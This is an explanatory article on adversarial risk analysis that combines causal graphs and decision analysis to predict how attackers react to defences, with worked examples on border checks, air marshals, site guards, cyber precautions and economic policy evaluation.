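# Adversarial risk analysis with causal graphs: predicting how an attacker reacts to a defence

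## What must a defender predict, and what tools does the prediction need?

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a kind of decision analysis that advises only one side, a defender who must choose a protective measure knowing that an intelligent attacker may respond to it. The analyst models the attacker's decision from his point of view, accounts for everything the defender does not know about him, and derives a probability for each action he might take. The defender then picks the measure with the best average result. Since 2024, a group of statisticians centred on the University of Warwick has combined ARA with causal graphs, which are diagrams of a probability model whose structure should still hold after someone intervenes in the system.

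Ramiah, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation*, develop the combination using an example. A border force learns that an enemy may try to slip an agent into the country through one of three ports. The force has a rough idea of which port the agent would choose and how likely the police at each port are to catch him; they are more likely to catch him at port 3 than at port 2. It is considering tightening checks at port 1 enough to catch him for certain if he tries to enter there, while changing nothing at the other two ports. In this simple version, the force cares only about whether it catches him.

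If the agent arrives at port 1 unaware of the new checks, they can only help the defender. If he hears about them while he is waiting outside, he might go to port 2 or port 3 instead, or give up. His response depends on what he wants (an agent who dreads capture may turn back where a bolder one would try another port), whether he knows about the checks, and whether he can reach another port. Ramiah and colleagues classify these factors as the attacker's intent, knowledge and capability.

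The border force must predict how well the checks will work on someone who meets them and what the agent will do if he finds out about them. The checks are an *intervention*, written d, and one option for d is to do nothing. The agent's *reaction* is the change in his behaviour once he learns of an intervention.

### Probabilities, and what the outcomes are worth

The force has too few past cases to estimate by counting how often this enemy uses port 1. Its probabilities are therefore *subjective*, meaning that each measures how strongly a particular person believes something, given what she knows. One analyst might give port 1 a probability of 0.5 because of an informer's report, while a colleague who distrusts the informer gives it 0.3. Each analyst's probabilities must still follow the rules of probability. If the agent does come, and only these three ports are open to him, the probabilities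 for the ports must add up to 1.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another, written with a vertical bar. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, have an example in which the US Department of Homeland Security decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights. If terrorists try to hijack a plane, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 given marshals and 0.8 given none. The department also scores each outcome on a scale of utility, a number for how good the outcome is in its eyes, with the cost of the marshals included:

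| | Utility if a hijacking succeeds | Utility if none succeeds | Probability that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 0 | 80 | 0.1 |
| No marshals | 10 | 100 | 0.8 |

*Expected utility* is the average of an option's utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If terrorists are certain to try, marshals are worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 80 = 72, and going without them is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. If terrorists are certain not to try, marshals are worth 80 and going without them is worth 100. Marshals are the better choice only when the probability of an attempt is above about 0.31. The department could therefore choose badly even if everything in the table is right, because the better choice depends on how likely the terrorists are to decide to try.

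In Rios and Rios Insua's example, the terrorists do not know whether there are marshals on board, so the probability of an attempt is the same in both rows. If that probability is 0.3, going without marshals wins narrowly, by 78.4 to 77.6. If the terrorists did find out, and news of marshals cut the probability from 0.3 to 0.05 with everything else unchanged, having marshals would be worth 79.6 and would win. The department therefore needs a separate *attack probability* for each defence, written p(a | d), which is the defender's probability that the attacker chooses option a once defence d is in place. The main task of ARA is to work out this probability.

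### Networks, and what happens when somebody intervenes

Once a problem has more than a few uncertain quantities, it needs some bookkeeping. The usual tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows that never lead round in a circle. Each variable comes with a table of probabilities that depend only on its parents, the variables whose arrows point straight at it. To find the probability of a complete state of affairs, multiply one entry from each table:

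P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The tables are the *factors* of the model. Much of the model's information is in its missing arrows. If no arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one, somebody who knows the later variable's parents learns nothing more about it from the earlier variable.

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) illustrates this with a state that wants to deter an attack. The state may be strong or weak, it threatens retaliation explicitly or vaguely, and its rival attacks or holds back. Strength influences the message, and both influence the rival, so the model has three factors: P(strength) × P(message | strength) × P(attack | strength, message).

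Some invented numbers show why the factors are useful. Suppose half of all such states are strong, and that strong states send an explicit threat 80% of the time and weak ones 20%. Rivals attack a strong state with probability 0.1 after an explicit threat and 0.2 after a vague one. For a weak state, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. An explicit threat therefore lowers the probability of attack by 0.1, whether the state is strong or weak. In the records, however, attacks follow 18% of explicit threats and 52% of vague ones. Most of that gap arises because explicit threats come mainly from strong states, which rivals attack less often.

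The computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do* operation separates the two. To predict what happens if somebody forces the message to be explicit, we replace the factor for the message with one that makes "explicit" certain and keep the other two factors. Half the states are still strong, so the probability of attack is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. If somebody forces the message to be vague, the probability is 0.40, so the wording itself accounts for a difference of 0.1. If an intervention only makes explicit threats more common, the new factor is a table with different odds, and the rest of the calculation works the same way.

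The records in this example come from what Ramiah and colleagues call the *idle system*, which is the system as it runs when the defender does not intervene. "Idle" refers only to the defender, since agents may still be crossing borders and police may still be catching some of them. A defender usually has evidence about the idle system but wants to predict how the system will behave after she intervenes. A *causal graph* is a diagram whose structure she assumes to hold in both cases. If she is right, she can carry most of her factors across and reassess only the few that the intervention affects. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* (2024) calls for a causal network in policing because officers need to know what will happen if they merely watch a crime develop and what will happen if they step in.

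The prediction depends on which factors the intervention leaves unchanged. In the deterrence example, the do operation leaves P(attack | strength, message) unchanged, and this factor describes how the attacker behaves. Keeping it fixed is reasonable if the attacker has no idea that anyone has interfered with the message, but much less reasonable if the attacker has found out.

An *influence diagram* is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and utilities. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues draw uncertain events as circles, decisions as squares and utilities as hexagons. An arrow into a square shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. In the marshals example, the department's diagram has a square for its own choice, circles for what the terrorists do and whether they succeed, and a hexagon for the utility of the result. The terrorists'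 choice is a circle because the department does not control it, but it would be a square in a diagram of the terrorists' own problem. ARA uses that second diagram to estimate the probabilities of the terrorists' choices in the department's diagram. When analysts combine both sides' problems in one diagram, an arrow from the defender's square to the attacker's means that the attacker sees the defender's choice before making his own.

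### Trees, for stories that branch unevenly

Bayesian networks work best when every variable has a value in every case, but this is seldom true of plots. If the enemy never sends an agent, there is no port for him to choose and no check for him to pass. Calley and Williamson (2025), in *stCEG*, give another example, that a hospital cannot schedule a second operation for a patient who died during the first. An *event tree* handles such cases by leaving out impossible branches. It starts from a single point, the root, and splits wherever events could go more than one way. The probabilities on the branches at each split add up to 1, and the probability of a complete sequence of events is the product of the probabilities along its path.

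The border story can be drawn as a small tree. At the root, the enemy either sends an agent or does not. If he sends one, the tree splits into three ports, and at each port the police either catch the agent or miss him. The tree has seven possible stories and five branching points, and the probabilities at each branching point form one factor. Suppose the force assigns a probability of 0.8 to the enemy sending an agent, 0.3 to the agent choosing port 2 if he is sent, and 0.6 to the police there missing him. The probability that he gets in through port 2 is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.14.

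Larger trees soon become unreadable, and a *chain event graph* condenses them. Thwaites and Smith (2017) explain the method in *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games*. Two branching points share a colour if the same things can happen next with the same probabilities. They merge into one if all the later possibilities and their probabilities also match. In the border story, two ports with equally good police would merge, because nothing happens after the check.

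Sharing a colour is not always enough for a merger, as Thwaites and Smith's example of an oil prospector shows. The prospector can test some ground at a cost of 10 or sell the test to a rival for 20.

The test is equally likely to give a good result whether the prospector or the rival does it, so the two points where the result arrives share a colour. They stay separate because a good result lets the prospector drill if the prospector did the test, but leaves the prospector with nothing if the rival did. After a bad result, the right to drill returns to the prospector even if the rival did the test. Everything that can follow is then the same in both cases, so the two points after a bad result merge.

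Colours also reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. Calley and Williamson build a tree of London homicides that splits by method of killing and then by the victim's sex. They give the same colour to killings with blunt and sharp implements, so both share one pair of probabilities for the victim's sex. Their starting belief is weighted as 100 imaginary cases, 27 with female victims and 73 with male. The data add 67 female and 87 male victims, making 94 female victims out of 254, so the probability of a female victim rises from 0.27 to 0.37.

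The do operation carries over to these graphs with little change. It sends every case that reaches a chosen point down a chosen branch, by giving that branch probability 1 and the others 0. Stricter checks at port 1 do this to the branch on which the police there catch the agent. The method of adding up past cases does not carry over so easily. Records of the idle system can supply many of the factors, but they hardly ever cover an attacker's reaction to a measure nobody has yet taken. Ramiah and colleagues expect defenders to rely on expert judgement for at least some of the missing factors.

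### Where the method came from

People assigned subjective probabilities to an opponent's moves long before they used causal graphs to do so. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, explored what this would mean for game theory, which had mostly looked for solutions that rational players would reach together. In the same issue of the journal, the game theorist John Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that the approach discarded the valuable information that players are rational and expect each other to be. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, set out a framework that uses part of this information. The defender still uses her own probabilities, but she can derive them from a model of how the attacker reasons. Meanwhile, researchers began applying chain event graphs, which date from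 2008, to adversarial problems. Thwaites and Smith used them in 2017 to analyse a contest between a government department and the provider of a radicalising website. Ramiah and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2024 with the border story. Ramiah, Hastie and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Analysis of the Plots of Intelligent Adversaries*, extended the approach to plots that require a sequence of preparatory phases, using a planned terrorist attack as their example.

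## Why does a model of the undisturbed system mislead once the attacker learns of a measure?

A defender has no data on the effects of a measure she has not yet taken, so she has to base her forecast on what she knows of the undisturbed system. Ramiah and colleagues describe in general terms how much of the model of that system must still hold after the measure is taken for this to work. Their account covers Bayesian networks, chain event graphs and several other kinds of diagram.

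Let ξ stand for a complete description of what happens. In the border story, ξ records whether the enemy sends an agent, which port the agent tries and whether the police catch him. For each intervention d, the defender has a list of factors and a rule f that combines them into a probability for every possible ξ:

p_d(ξ) = f(p_d1, p_d2, …, p_dm)

The graph determines which factors are on the list and how f combines them. For the networks and trees of the previous section, f multiplies them. The graph and f must stay the same under every intervention the defender is considering, including doing nothing, but the factors may change. For each intervention d, she can copy some factors from the idle model and must replace the rest. She then uses f to compute the probabilities under d, and from those the expected utility of d. This saves work only if she can copy most of the factors.

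Pearl's do operation is a simple case of this map. In the deterrence example, it replaced one factor and copied the other two. Ramiah and colleagues note that such a simple map holds in surprisingly many settings, especially in medicine and public health, but usually fails in military and criminal ones.

### Two sites and one guard

For example, suppose 70% of attacks fall on site X and 30% on site Y, and half the attacks on each site succeed. The model has three factors: the split of attacks between the sites, the success rate at X and the success rate at Y. The defender is considering posting a guard at X, which would cut the success rate there to 10%.

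If she follows the do operation, she replaces the success rate at X and copies the other two factors. Overall success then falls from 0.50 to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22, and the guard looks like an excellent investment. But if the attackers hear about the guard and all go to Y, overall success is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.50, exactly what it was before. Other reactions give other answers:

| What the attackers who were bound for X do | Successes per 100 planned attacks |
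|---|---|
| All carry on | 22 |
| Half switch to Y | 36 |
| All switch to Y | 50 |
| All give up | 15 |

The forecast of 22 is therefore too optimistic if attackers switch and too pessimistic if they give up.

In the first three rows, the multiplication works as it did before, and only the split between the sites changes. The new split is hard to justify. In the idle graph, the attacker chooses a site and then meets whatever protection is there. The guard changes what happens at that later step, and nothing in the graph connects it to the earlier choice. The defender can write in a split of 0 to 100 by hand, but nothing in the graph supports that split over 35 to 65. Ramiah and colleagues say that rules of this kind "look mysterious", because an intervention seems to alter the probability of an earlier event for reasons the graph does not contain.

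The attacker makes a plan, hears about the guard and may then make another. The idle graph includes only one choice because the undisturbed system had no guard to hear about. Ramiah and colleagues fix this by adding nodes for what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which makes the idle model a summary of a more detailed one.

Some factors may well stay the same when attackers react. The success rate at Y could still be 0.5 when more attackers turn up there, although it would rise if those who used to attack X were more skilled. In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) study which relationships a forecaster can rely on when people respond to her forecasts. In one example, an insurer sets premiums using a car's colour and its number of safety features. Both are correlated with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A driver who learns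 the pricing rule can choose another colour and pay less while remaining just as likely to claim. If he adds safety features instead, both his premium and his risk fall.

Kühne and colleagues assume that drivers can change their cars but not how a claim depends on its direct causes. An insurer who bases her prices on that relationship therefore cannot be fooled by a driver who repaints his car. In the two-site example, the success rate for a given site and level of protection likewise stays the same however attackers respond. But the defender also needs to know how many attackers will come to each site, and attackers can change that.

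### When the idle model is enough

If the attacker never discovers the measure, the defender can leave the attacker's choices unchanged in the model. In the border story, suppose the enemy sends an agent with probability 0.8, the agent picks port 1 with probability 0.5, and the police there currently catch 30% of those who try. Making capture at port 1 certain raises the probability of catching an unaware agent by 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.28. None of these factors can be negative, so checks that cost nothing cannot hurt the defender while the agent is unaware of them. But Ramiah and colleagues point out that an attacker with any sources of intelligence will eventually discover, at least in part, a measure that stays in place long enough. The defender then needs a model of how the attacker will react.

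The defender can also rely on the idle model if the attacker knows about the measure but cannot respond to it, even by abandoning the attempt. An agent outside port 1 who cannot reach the other ports can still go home, in which case the police will not catch him.

Or the attacker may be able to respond but have no reason to. If attacks on Y succeeded only 5% of the time, an attacker who cared only about success would keep attacking X after the guard arrived, since those attacks would still succeed 10% of the time. To be confident that he won't respond, the defender has to know something about his aims, so she has already begun to model him.

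The designers of a simulation can fix the attacker's behaviour. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) analyses CAGE-2, a benchmark in which a defender protects a computer network from an intruder. The paper uses a causal model with interventions and no game theory, because the attacker follows the same strategy whatever the defender does. That is a sound choice for the benchmark, but a defence that does well there could do much worse against an intruder who adapts.

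### Why past defences can look useless

The two-site example assumed that the figures for the undisturbed system were correct. Real records can mislead even before anyone reacts to a new measure. People tend to put guards where they expect attacks, so a defender who compares past attack rates at guarded and unguarded sites may misjudge the effect of a guard.

Suppose half of a large number of sites are tempting targets. Guards protect 80% of the tempting sites and 20% of the others, and the probabilities of an attack are as follows:

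| | With a guard | Without a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting site | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Other site | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A guard lowers the probability of an attack by 0.1, whether or not the site is tempting. In the records, however, attackers strike 42% of guarded sites and only 28% of unguarded ones, because four out of five guarded sites are tempting. A defender who relied on the raw figures would conclude that guards attract attacks. Statisticians call this *confounding*, which occurs when a common cause, here the site's appeal, influences both the defence and the attack.

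The deterrence example from the previous section has the same structure, since a state's strength affects both the message it sends and its rival's decision. Vonk and colleagues correct for this by averaging over strength:

P(attack | do(explicit)) = Σ P(attack | explicit, strength) × P(strength)

The sum weights strong and weak states by their shares of all states, while the raw records weight them by their shares of the states that sent explicit threats. Confounding made those threats look more effective than they were, but it makes the guards look harmful. The same formula gives an attack probability of 0.30 with a guard and 0.40 without one, which matches the true difference of 0.1.

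The problem arises whenever someone judges a plan by how it worked for other people. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) explains that the analyst has to remove the influence of whatever signals prompted those people to act. In a causal graph, this means cutting the arrows that lead into their decision.

The formula works only if the analyst has measured the common causes, which is hard with real defences. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed a government survey of Israeli companies, using the 993 firms that knew of official guidance on cyber defence. The survey covered 20 security precautions, such as two-factor authentication, and recorded whether the firm had had to handle an attack in the past year. The researchers controlled for size, revenue, industry and online activity,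 which make some firms more attractive targets. Even so, each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher probability of an incident. One likely reason is that firms buy protection after an attack, and the survey did not record when they had bought it.

To avoid this problem, Gandal and colleagues used the government's guidance, issued in 2017, well before the period the survey asked about. The 384 firms that said they had fully implemented it averaged 15.8 precautions, compared with 14.7 at the rest. Of those 384 firms, 42% had handled an incident, compared with 49% of the others. The researchers treated full implementation as a sign of a vigilant firm, and assumed that vigilance affects incidents only by leading firms to take more precautions. On that assumption, each additional precaution *lowers* the probability of an incident by 4.7 points.

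The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.09), and a vigilant firm may well do useful things that were not on the survey's list. Some firms may also have implemented the guidance because of an earlier incident, which the researchers think would make the true benefit larger than their estimate. The change of sign is better supported than the exact figure, and it fits a wider pattern in cyber risk research that Woods and Böhme describe in *SoK*. Simple statistics can link higher security spending, or even installing updates, to more break-ins, but security measures turn out to matter once researchers account for how exposed and how threatened each organisation is.

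Confounding does not arise if nothing that affects the attacker also influences the defender's choice. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) models a state that is choosing how to deter hostile acts short of open war, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. No arrow in the diagram leads into the defender's choice, so the probability of an attack given a measure is the same as the probability after someone imposes that measure. The estimates of how well each measure deters come from policy experts and published work. This avoids confounding as long as the experts judge what a measure would do, but an expert who relies on raw frequencies from the past reintroduces it.

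Correcting for confounding does not account for how attackers react to a defence. In the example with many sites, the figure of 0.5 for tempting sites with a guard reflects how attackers behaved while some other tempting sites had none. If they avoided guarded sites by going to unguarded ones, some of the attacks that guards seemed to prevent happened elsewhere, and a defender who guarded every site would not get the full reduction of 0.1. The Israeli survey also cannot show whether attackers who avoided well-protected firms went after others.

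### The same problem in economics

Robert Lucas described the same problem in economics in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists advised governments using statistical models of how households spend and how firms invest, with coefficients estimated from past data. To assess a new policy, they changed the policy in the model and kept the coefficients. Lucas objected that the coefficients reflect the choices people made under the old policy. People who understand that the policy has changed will choose differently, so the coefficients will change too. He therefore wrote the coefficients as a function of the policy, θ(λ). For much the same reason, a defender needs an attack probability for each defence, p(a | d), rather than a single p(a).

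One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that invest. The standard way to estimate its effect was to assume that firms would expect any change in the credit to be permanent. But governments often use such credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects the credit to end soon has a strong reason to invest while it lasts. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. In his simple model, its effect on the amount of equipment firms want is about 4.5 times what the standard method implies. He expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce this ratio, but still thought the true effect could be several times the standard estimate.

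Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy, because the forecasts did not depend on people's behaviour staying the same after such a change. A defender should be equally careful with a model that closely fits past attacks. The fit may show that she understands the idle system, but she cannot infer from it where attackers will go after she posts a guard.

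Economics also has a counterpart to the undiscovered measure, a policy change that the public has not yet noticed. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) concedes that its estimates from past data would fail if people noticed a systematic change in policy. It cites earlier work arguing that such estimates may still be usable when the change is so modest that the public would take a long time to notice it. Lucas was less confident that people would be slow to react, and pointed out that some policies, such as an openly temporary tax surcharge, change behaviour at once.

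He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take those citizens "into their confidence". If a government announces a clear rule, economists have some hope of working out how people will adapt to it. If it changes course without explanation, people learn of the change gradually and their response is unpredictable. This advice is awkward for a defender, who often has good reasons for secrecy. A secret guard keeps the model of the undisturbed system valid for a while, but once word starts to leak, she has to predict the attacker's reaction without knowing how much he has heard. If she announces the guard, he can react immediately, but she no longer has to guess whether he knows about it.

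Economists disagree about how much Lucas's criticism matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts a 2005 study by Rudebusch, which found that the criticism had only modest importance for models of monetary policy, with a 2001 study by Lindé, which found that a standard test could not detect the problem in small samples. Defenders may have only a handful of attacks to study, so they may likewise find no sign that attackers reacted to earlier measures, even if the attackers did.

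## How are the probabilities of the attacker's options worked out?

A defender can seldom work out p(a | d) from past attacks, and experts do badly when asked for the number directly. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compares 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices of decisions in eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. ARA breaks the problem into smaller questions, about what the attacker wants and how he rates his chances, and computes the probability from the answers.

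The basic case is the *sequential defend-attack problem*. The defender chooses a defence d, the attacker sees it and chooses an option a, and an outcome s follows, such as a successful or a failed attack. (If he cannot see the defence he has to guess it, and she has to model his guess as well.) She needs three things:

- p(s | d, a), her probability for each outcome given what both sides do
- u_D(d, s), her own utility for each outcome, with the cost of the defence included
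- p(a | d), the attack probability for each of his options

The first two are the ordinary business of risk analysis. Once she has all three, the expected utility of a defence is

ψ_D(d) = Σₐ p(a | d) × [Σₛ p(s | d, a) × u_D(d, s)]

This is the air marshals calculation in general form. The sum in brackets is the value of the defence if the attacker picks option a.

To find p(a | d), the defender writes down the same kind of problem from the attacker's side. He has a utility U_A(a, s) for each outcome and a belief P_A(s | d, a) about how likely it is, so each option has an expected utility for him:

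Ψ_A(d, a) = Σₛ P_A(s | d, a) × U_A(a, s)

If the defender knew the attacker's utilities and beliefs exactly, she could work out his best option and give it probability 1. She doesn't, so she treats them as random. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains that, in practice, she assumes a general form for each and puts probability distributions on the parameters. The attack probability p(a | d) is then the probability that a has the highest Ψ_A. It reflects only the defender's uncertainty, because the model assumes that the attacker knows his own utilities and beliefs and picks the option he thinks is best.

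The formula seldom has a neat solution, so analysts usually simulate it. Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, set out the procedure:

1. Take one defence d.
2. Draw a utility function and a set of beliefs for the attacker from the defender's distributions. The draw describes one attacker she might be facing.
3. Work out the expected utility of each option for that attacker, and note which is best.
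4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The share of draws in which option a is best is the estimate of p(a | d).
5. Do the same for every other defence.
6. Put the results into the formula for ψ_D(d) and choose the defence with the highest value.

### A single decision to attack

Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues work through a very small example in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*. The defender chooses whether to defend, the attacker chooses whether to attack, and an attack either succeeds or fails.

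Utility scales have no natural zero or unit, so we can give a failed attack a utility of 0 and a successful one a utility of 1. Staying at home has a utility u between the two. If the attacker believes he would succeed with probability π, attacking has an expected utility of π × 1 + (1 − π) × 0 = π. He therefore attacks when π is greater than u, so u is the threshold for his perceived chance of success.

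The defender is unsure of both numbers. She gives u a Beta(1, 2) distribution, a spread over the values from 0 to 1 that favours the low ones and averages 1/3. She thinks he would rate his chances at somewhere between 0.5 and 1 if she does not defend, and between 0.1 and 0.4 if she does, with every value in each range equally likely. Five made-up draws show how the counting works:

| u | π, undefended | π, defended | If undefended, he | If defended, he |
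|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | attacks | attacks |
| 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.35 | attacks | attacks |
| 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.20 | attacks | stays at home |
| 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.30 | attacks | stays at home |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 | stays at home | stays at home |

The attack probability from these draws would be 4/5 without the defence and 2/5 with it. Ríos Insua and colleagues use a million draws and get 0.92 and 0.43.

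This example is simple enough to check by hand. Under a Beta(1, 2) distribution, the probability that u is below some value x is 1 − (1 − x)². The attack probability is the average of that expression over the values π might take:

- Undefended, 1 − π is uniform between 0 and 0.5, so its square averages 0.083 and the attack probability is 0.917.
- Defended, 1 − π is uniform between 0.6 and 0.9, so its square averages 0.57 and the attack probability is 0.43.

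If the defender had used her averages instead of full distributions, she would have concluded that the defence deters the attacker completely. Her average for u is 0.33, and her averages for π are 0.75 and 0.25. An attacker with exactly those values would certainly attack an undefended target and would never attack a defended one. Under her full distributions, he attacks a defended target more than two times in five.

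### One probability for each defence

In the other example from Ríos Insua and colleagues, a user must connect to a site and has three defences to choose from: a safe route for €150,000, a dangerous route for free, or the dangerous route with a security key for €50,000. On the dangerous route, a criminal may attack, and she then loses up to €200,000 more. She is strongly averse to large losses. Her utility for a total cost of x euros is 1 − e^(0.00003x), which is 0 when she pays nothing and falls more and more steeply as the cost grows.

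The criminal sees whether she has a key. An attack costs him between €10,000 and €20,000 and brings him up to €50,000, depending on the fraction of her assets he destroys. He expects that fraction to be about 0.6 without the key and 0.3 with it, and he likes taking risks. The simulation draws his costs, gains, beliefs and attitude to risk a million times and counts how often attacking is worthwhile for him.

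| Defence | Utility if not attacked | Expected utility if attacked | Attack probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | −89.02 | (no attack possible) | 0 | −89.02 |
| Dangerous route, no key | 0 | −162.32 | 0.66 | −107.13 |
| Dangerous route, key | −3.48 | −111.50 | 0.23 | −28.32 |

The key wins easily. It reduces the damage from an attack, but much of its value comes from putting the criminal off.

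If the user had ignored that second effect and assumed the attacker would attack 66% of the time whatever she did, she would have calculated the expected utility of the dangerous route with the key as 0.34 × (−3.48) + 0.66 × (−111.50), or about −74.8. She would still have chosen this route, but her estimate of its value would have been badly off. By her utility function, the route is as bad as a certain bill of about €113,000, whereas the mistaken figure corresponds to about €144,000. The safe route costs €150,000, so the mistake shrinks this route's advantage from about €37,000 to €6,000. If the key had cost €70,000 instead of €50,000, the mistake would have led her to wrongly take the safe route.

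In their published example, Ríos Insua and colleagues give one set of ranges for the criminal's beliefs in the prose and a different, mostly wider set in the algorithm listing. The ranges in the prose produce roughly the published probabilities. Those in the listing would raise the probability of an attack on the protected route to about one in three, though the key would still be the most likely choice.

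They also give 0.15 and 0.07 as the standard deviations of the user's losses, but these are the variances of the distributions they use. With a variance of 0.15, an attack on the unprotected route usually destroys either almost everything or almost nothing. If the standard deviations really were 0.15 and 0.07, the key would be worth about −9 and going without it about −34, so the safe route would drop from second place to last. The example demonstrates the method soundly, but its numbers are not suitable for use elsewhere.

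### Where the distributions come from

The probabilities depend on the distributions the defender supplies. Rios and Rios Insua say these can come from data on the attacker's past behaviour, from expert knowledge or, when she has neither, from a deliberately uninformative distribution.

For the attacker's beliefs, she can start from her own. If she thinks he knows about as much as she does, her probability that an attack succeeds is a reasonable guess at his, and she only has to say how far off it might be. Say she settles on an average of m and a variance of v. The matching beta distribution has the parameters

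α = m × (m(1 − m) − v) / v and β = (1 − m) × (m(1 − m) − v) / v

With m = 0.3 and v = 0.01, this gives Beta(6, 14). She can also update the distribution as attempts accumulate, by adding successes to the first parameter and failures to the second. After four successes in five attempts, it becomes Beta(10, 15), and its mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4. When an attack has more than two possible outcomes, she can instead use a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a set of probabilities that add up to 1.

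The attacker's utilities are harder to work out. If there are only three outcomes, the defender needs a single number, u, which an expert can supply by answering a concrete question. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, put such a question to 96 people in Spain in April 2019, when Theresa May was the British prime minister. They asked what May would do if she knew that her chance of winning an election was 100%, 90% and so on down. Each respondent's estimate of u is the lowest chance at which they said May would still call an election.

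Most attackers have several objectives, such as casualties, money and publicity. The defender can score each outcome on each objective and take a weighted sum of the scores. She is unsure of the weights, so she gives them a Dirichlet distribution too. Some quantities will also be correlated. For example, an attack that costs more usually has larger expected benefits, and Ríos Insua and colleagues warn that the defender then has to model costs and benefits jointly.

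She must also decide how the attacker feels about risk, which can matter as much as what he wants. In an example from Ekin and colleagues, a company chooses among ten security protocols. A hacker who attacks it gains €1.97 million if he succeeds and loses €0.53 million if he fails. His utility for a gain of x million is e^(rx), where a higher r means a greater taste for risk. When r is close to 0, he cares only about his average profit and attacks if his chance of success is above 21%. That threshold falls to 6% when r is 1 and to about 1% when r is 2.

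At the second-strongest level of protection, an attack has a 5% chance of success. A company that assumed r was 1 would conclude that the hacker stays away, and would choose this level. Ekin and colleagues instead let r lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and also treated the hacker's belief about his chances as uncertain. The probability of an attack at that level is then about 0.4, and the best choice becomes the strongest protocol, which is safer but more cumbersome.

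Experts may find it hard to put numbers on an attacker's goals. In *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments*, Wang and Bier (2013) ask experts only to rank targets by how attractive they are to the attacker. In *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, Wang (2013) describes how to turn the rankings into a distribution over the attacker's weights.

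Suppose target 1 offers the attacker only casualties and target 2 only symbolism, and let w be his weight on casualties. He prefers target 1 when w is above 0.5. The analyst starts with every value of w equally likely, so each target comes first half the time. If one expert in three ranks target 1 first, the analyst makes the smallest change to this distribution that gives target 1 a 1/3 probability of coming first. She does this by scaling down the probabilities of values above 0.5 and scaling up those of values below it. The average weight on casualties falls from 0.50 to 0.42, but high weights remain possible to reflect the minority ranking, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

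Wang also adds an attribute that stands for anything the attacker cares about that the defender has not thought of. If the defender gives some probability to every possible weight and every possible score on this attribute, no target has an attack probability of exactly zero, however unattractive it looks and however much she spends on protecting it. This helps prevent the model from ruling out an attack that later happens. Wang also finds that a defender who is very unsure of the attacker's capabilities will generally gain little from estimating his intent precisely, so she may do better to learn more about what he can do.

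### Attackers who do not maximise anything

This assumes that the attacker picks the option with the highest expected utility. Banks and colleagues call doubt about that assumption *concept uncertainty*, and distinguish it from uncertainty about his goals and beliefs and from chance in the outcome. The defender can handle it by giving a probability to each way the attacker might make his decision and averaging the results.

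For instance, she might give a probability of 1/3 to each of three kinds of attacker in the first example. The first weighs up his options as before. The second acts from habit and ignores the defence. If he attacked on six of the last eight occasions, and she cautiously adds one imaginary attack and one imaginary non-attack, she estimates his probability of attacking as 7/10. The third tosses a coin. The attack probability is then (0.92 + 0.70 + 0.50)/3 = 0.71 without the defence and (0.43 + 0.70 + 0.50)/3 = 0.54 with it. Defending lowers it by 0.16, compared with 0.49 for the first kind of attacker alone, because the other two don't react to what she does.

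Gomez and colleagues borrow some further rules from economists' models of consumer choice, in which a person usually picks the better option but sometimes slips. In the *logit* rule, the probability of attacking is e^π / (e^π + e^u). A simpler rule makes it proportional to utility, π / (π + u). The table applies each rule to the average values in the first example and sets the results beside the original ones:

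| How the attacker decides | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better option, values known exactly | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Logit rule, values known exactly | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Proportional rule, values known exactly | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Always takes the better option, values uncertain | 0.92 | 0.43 |

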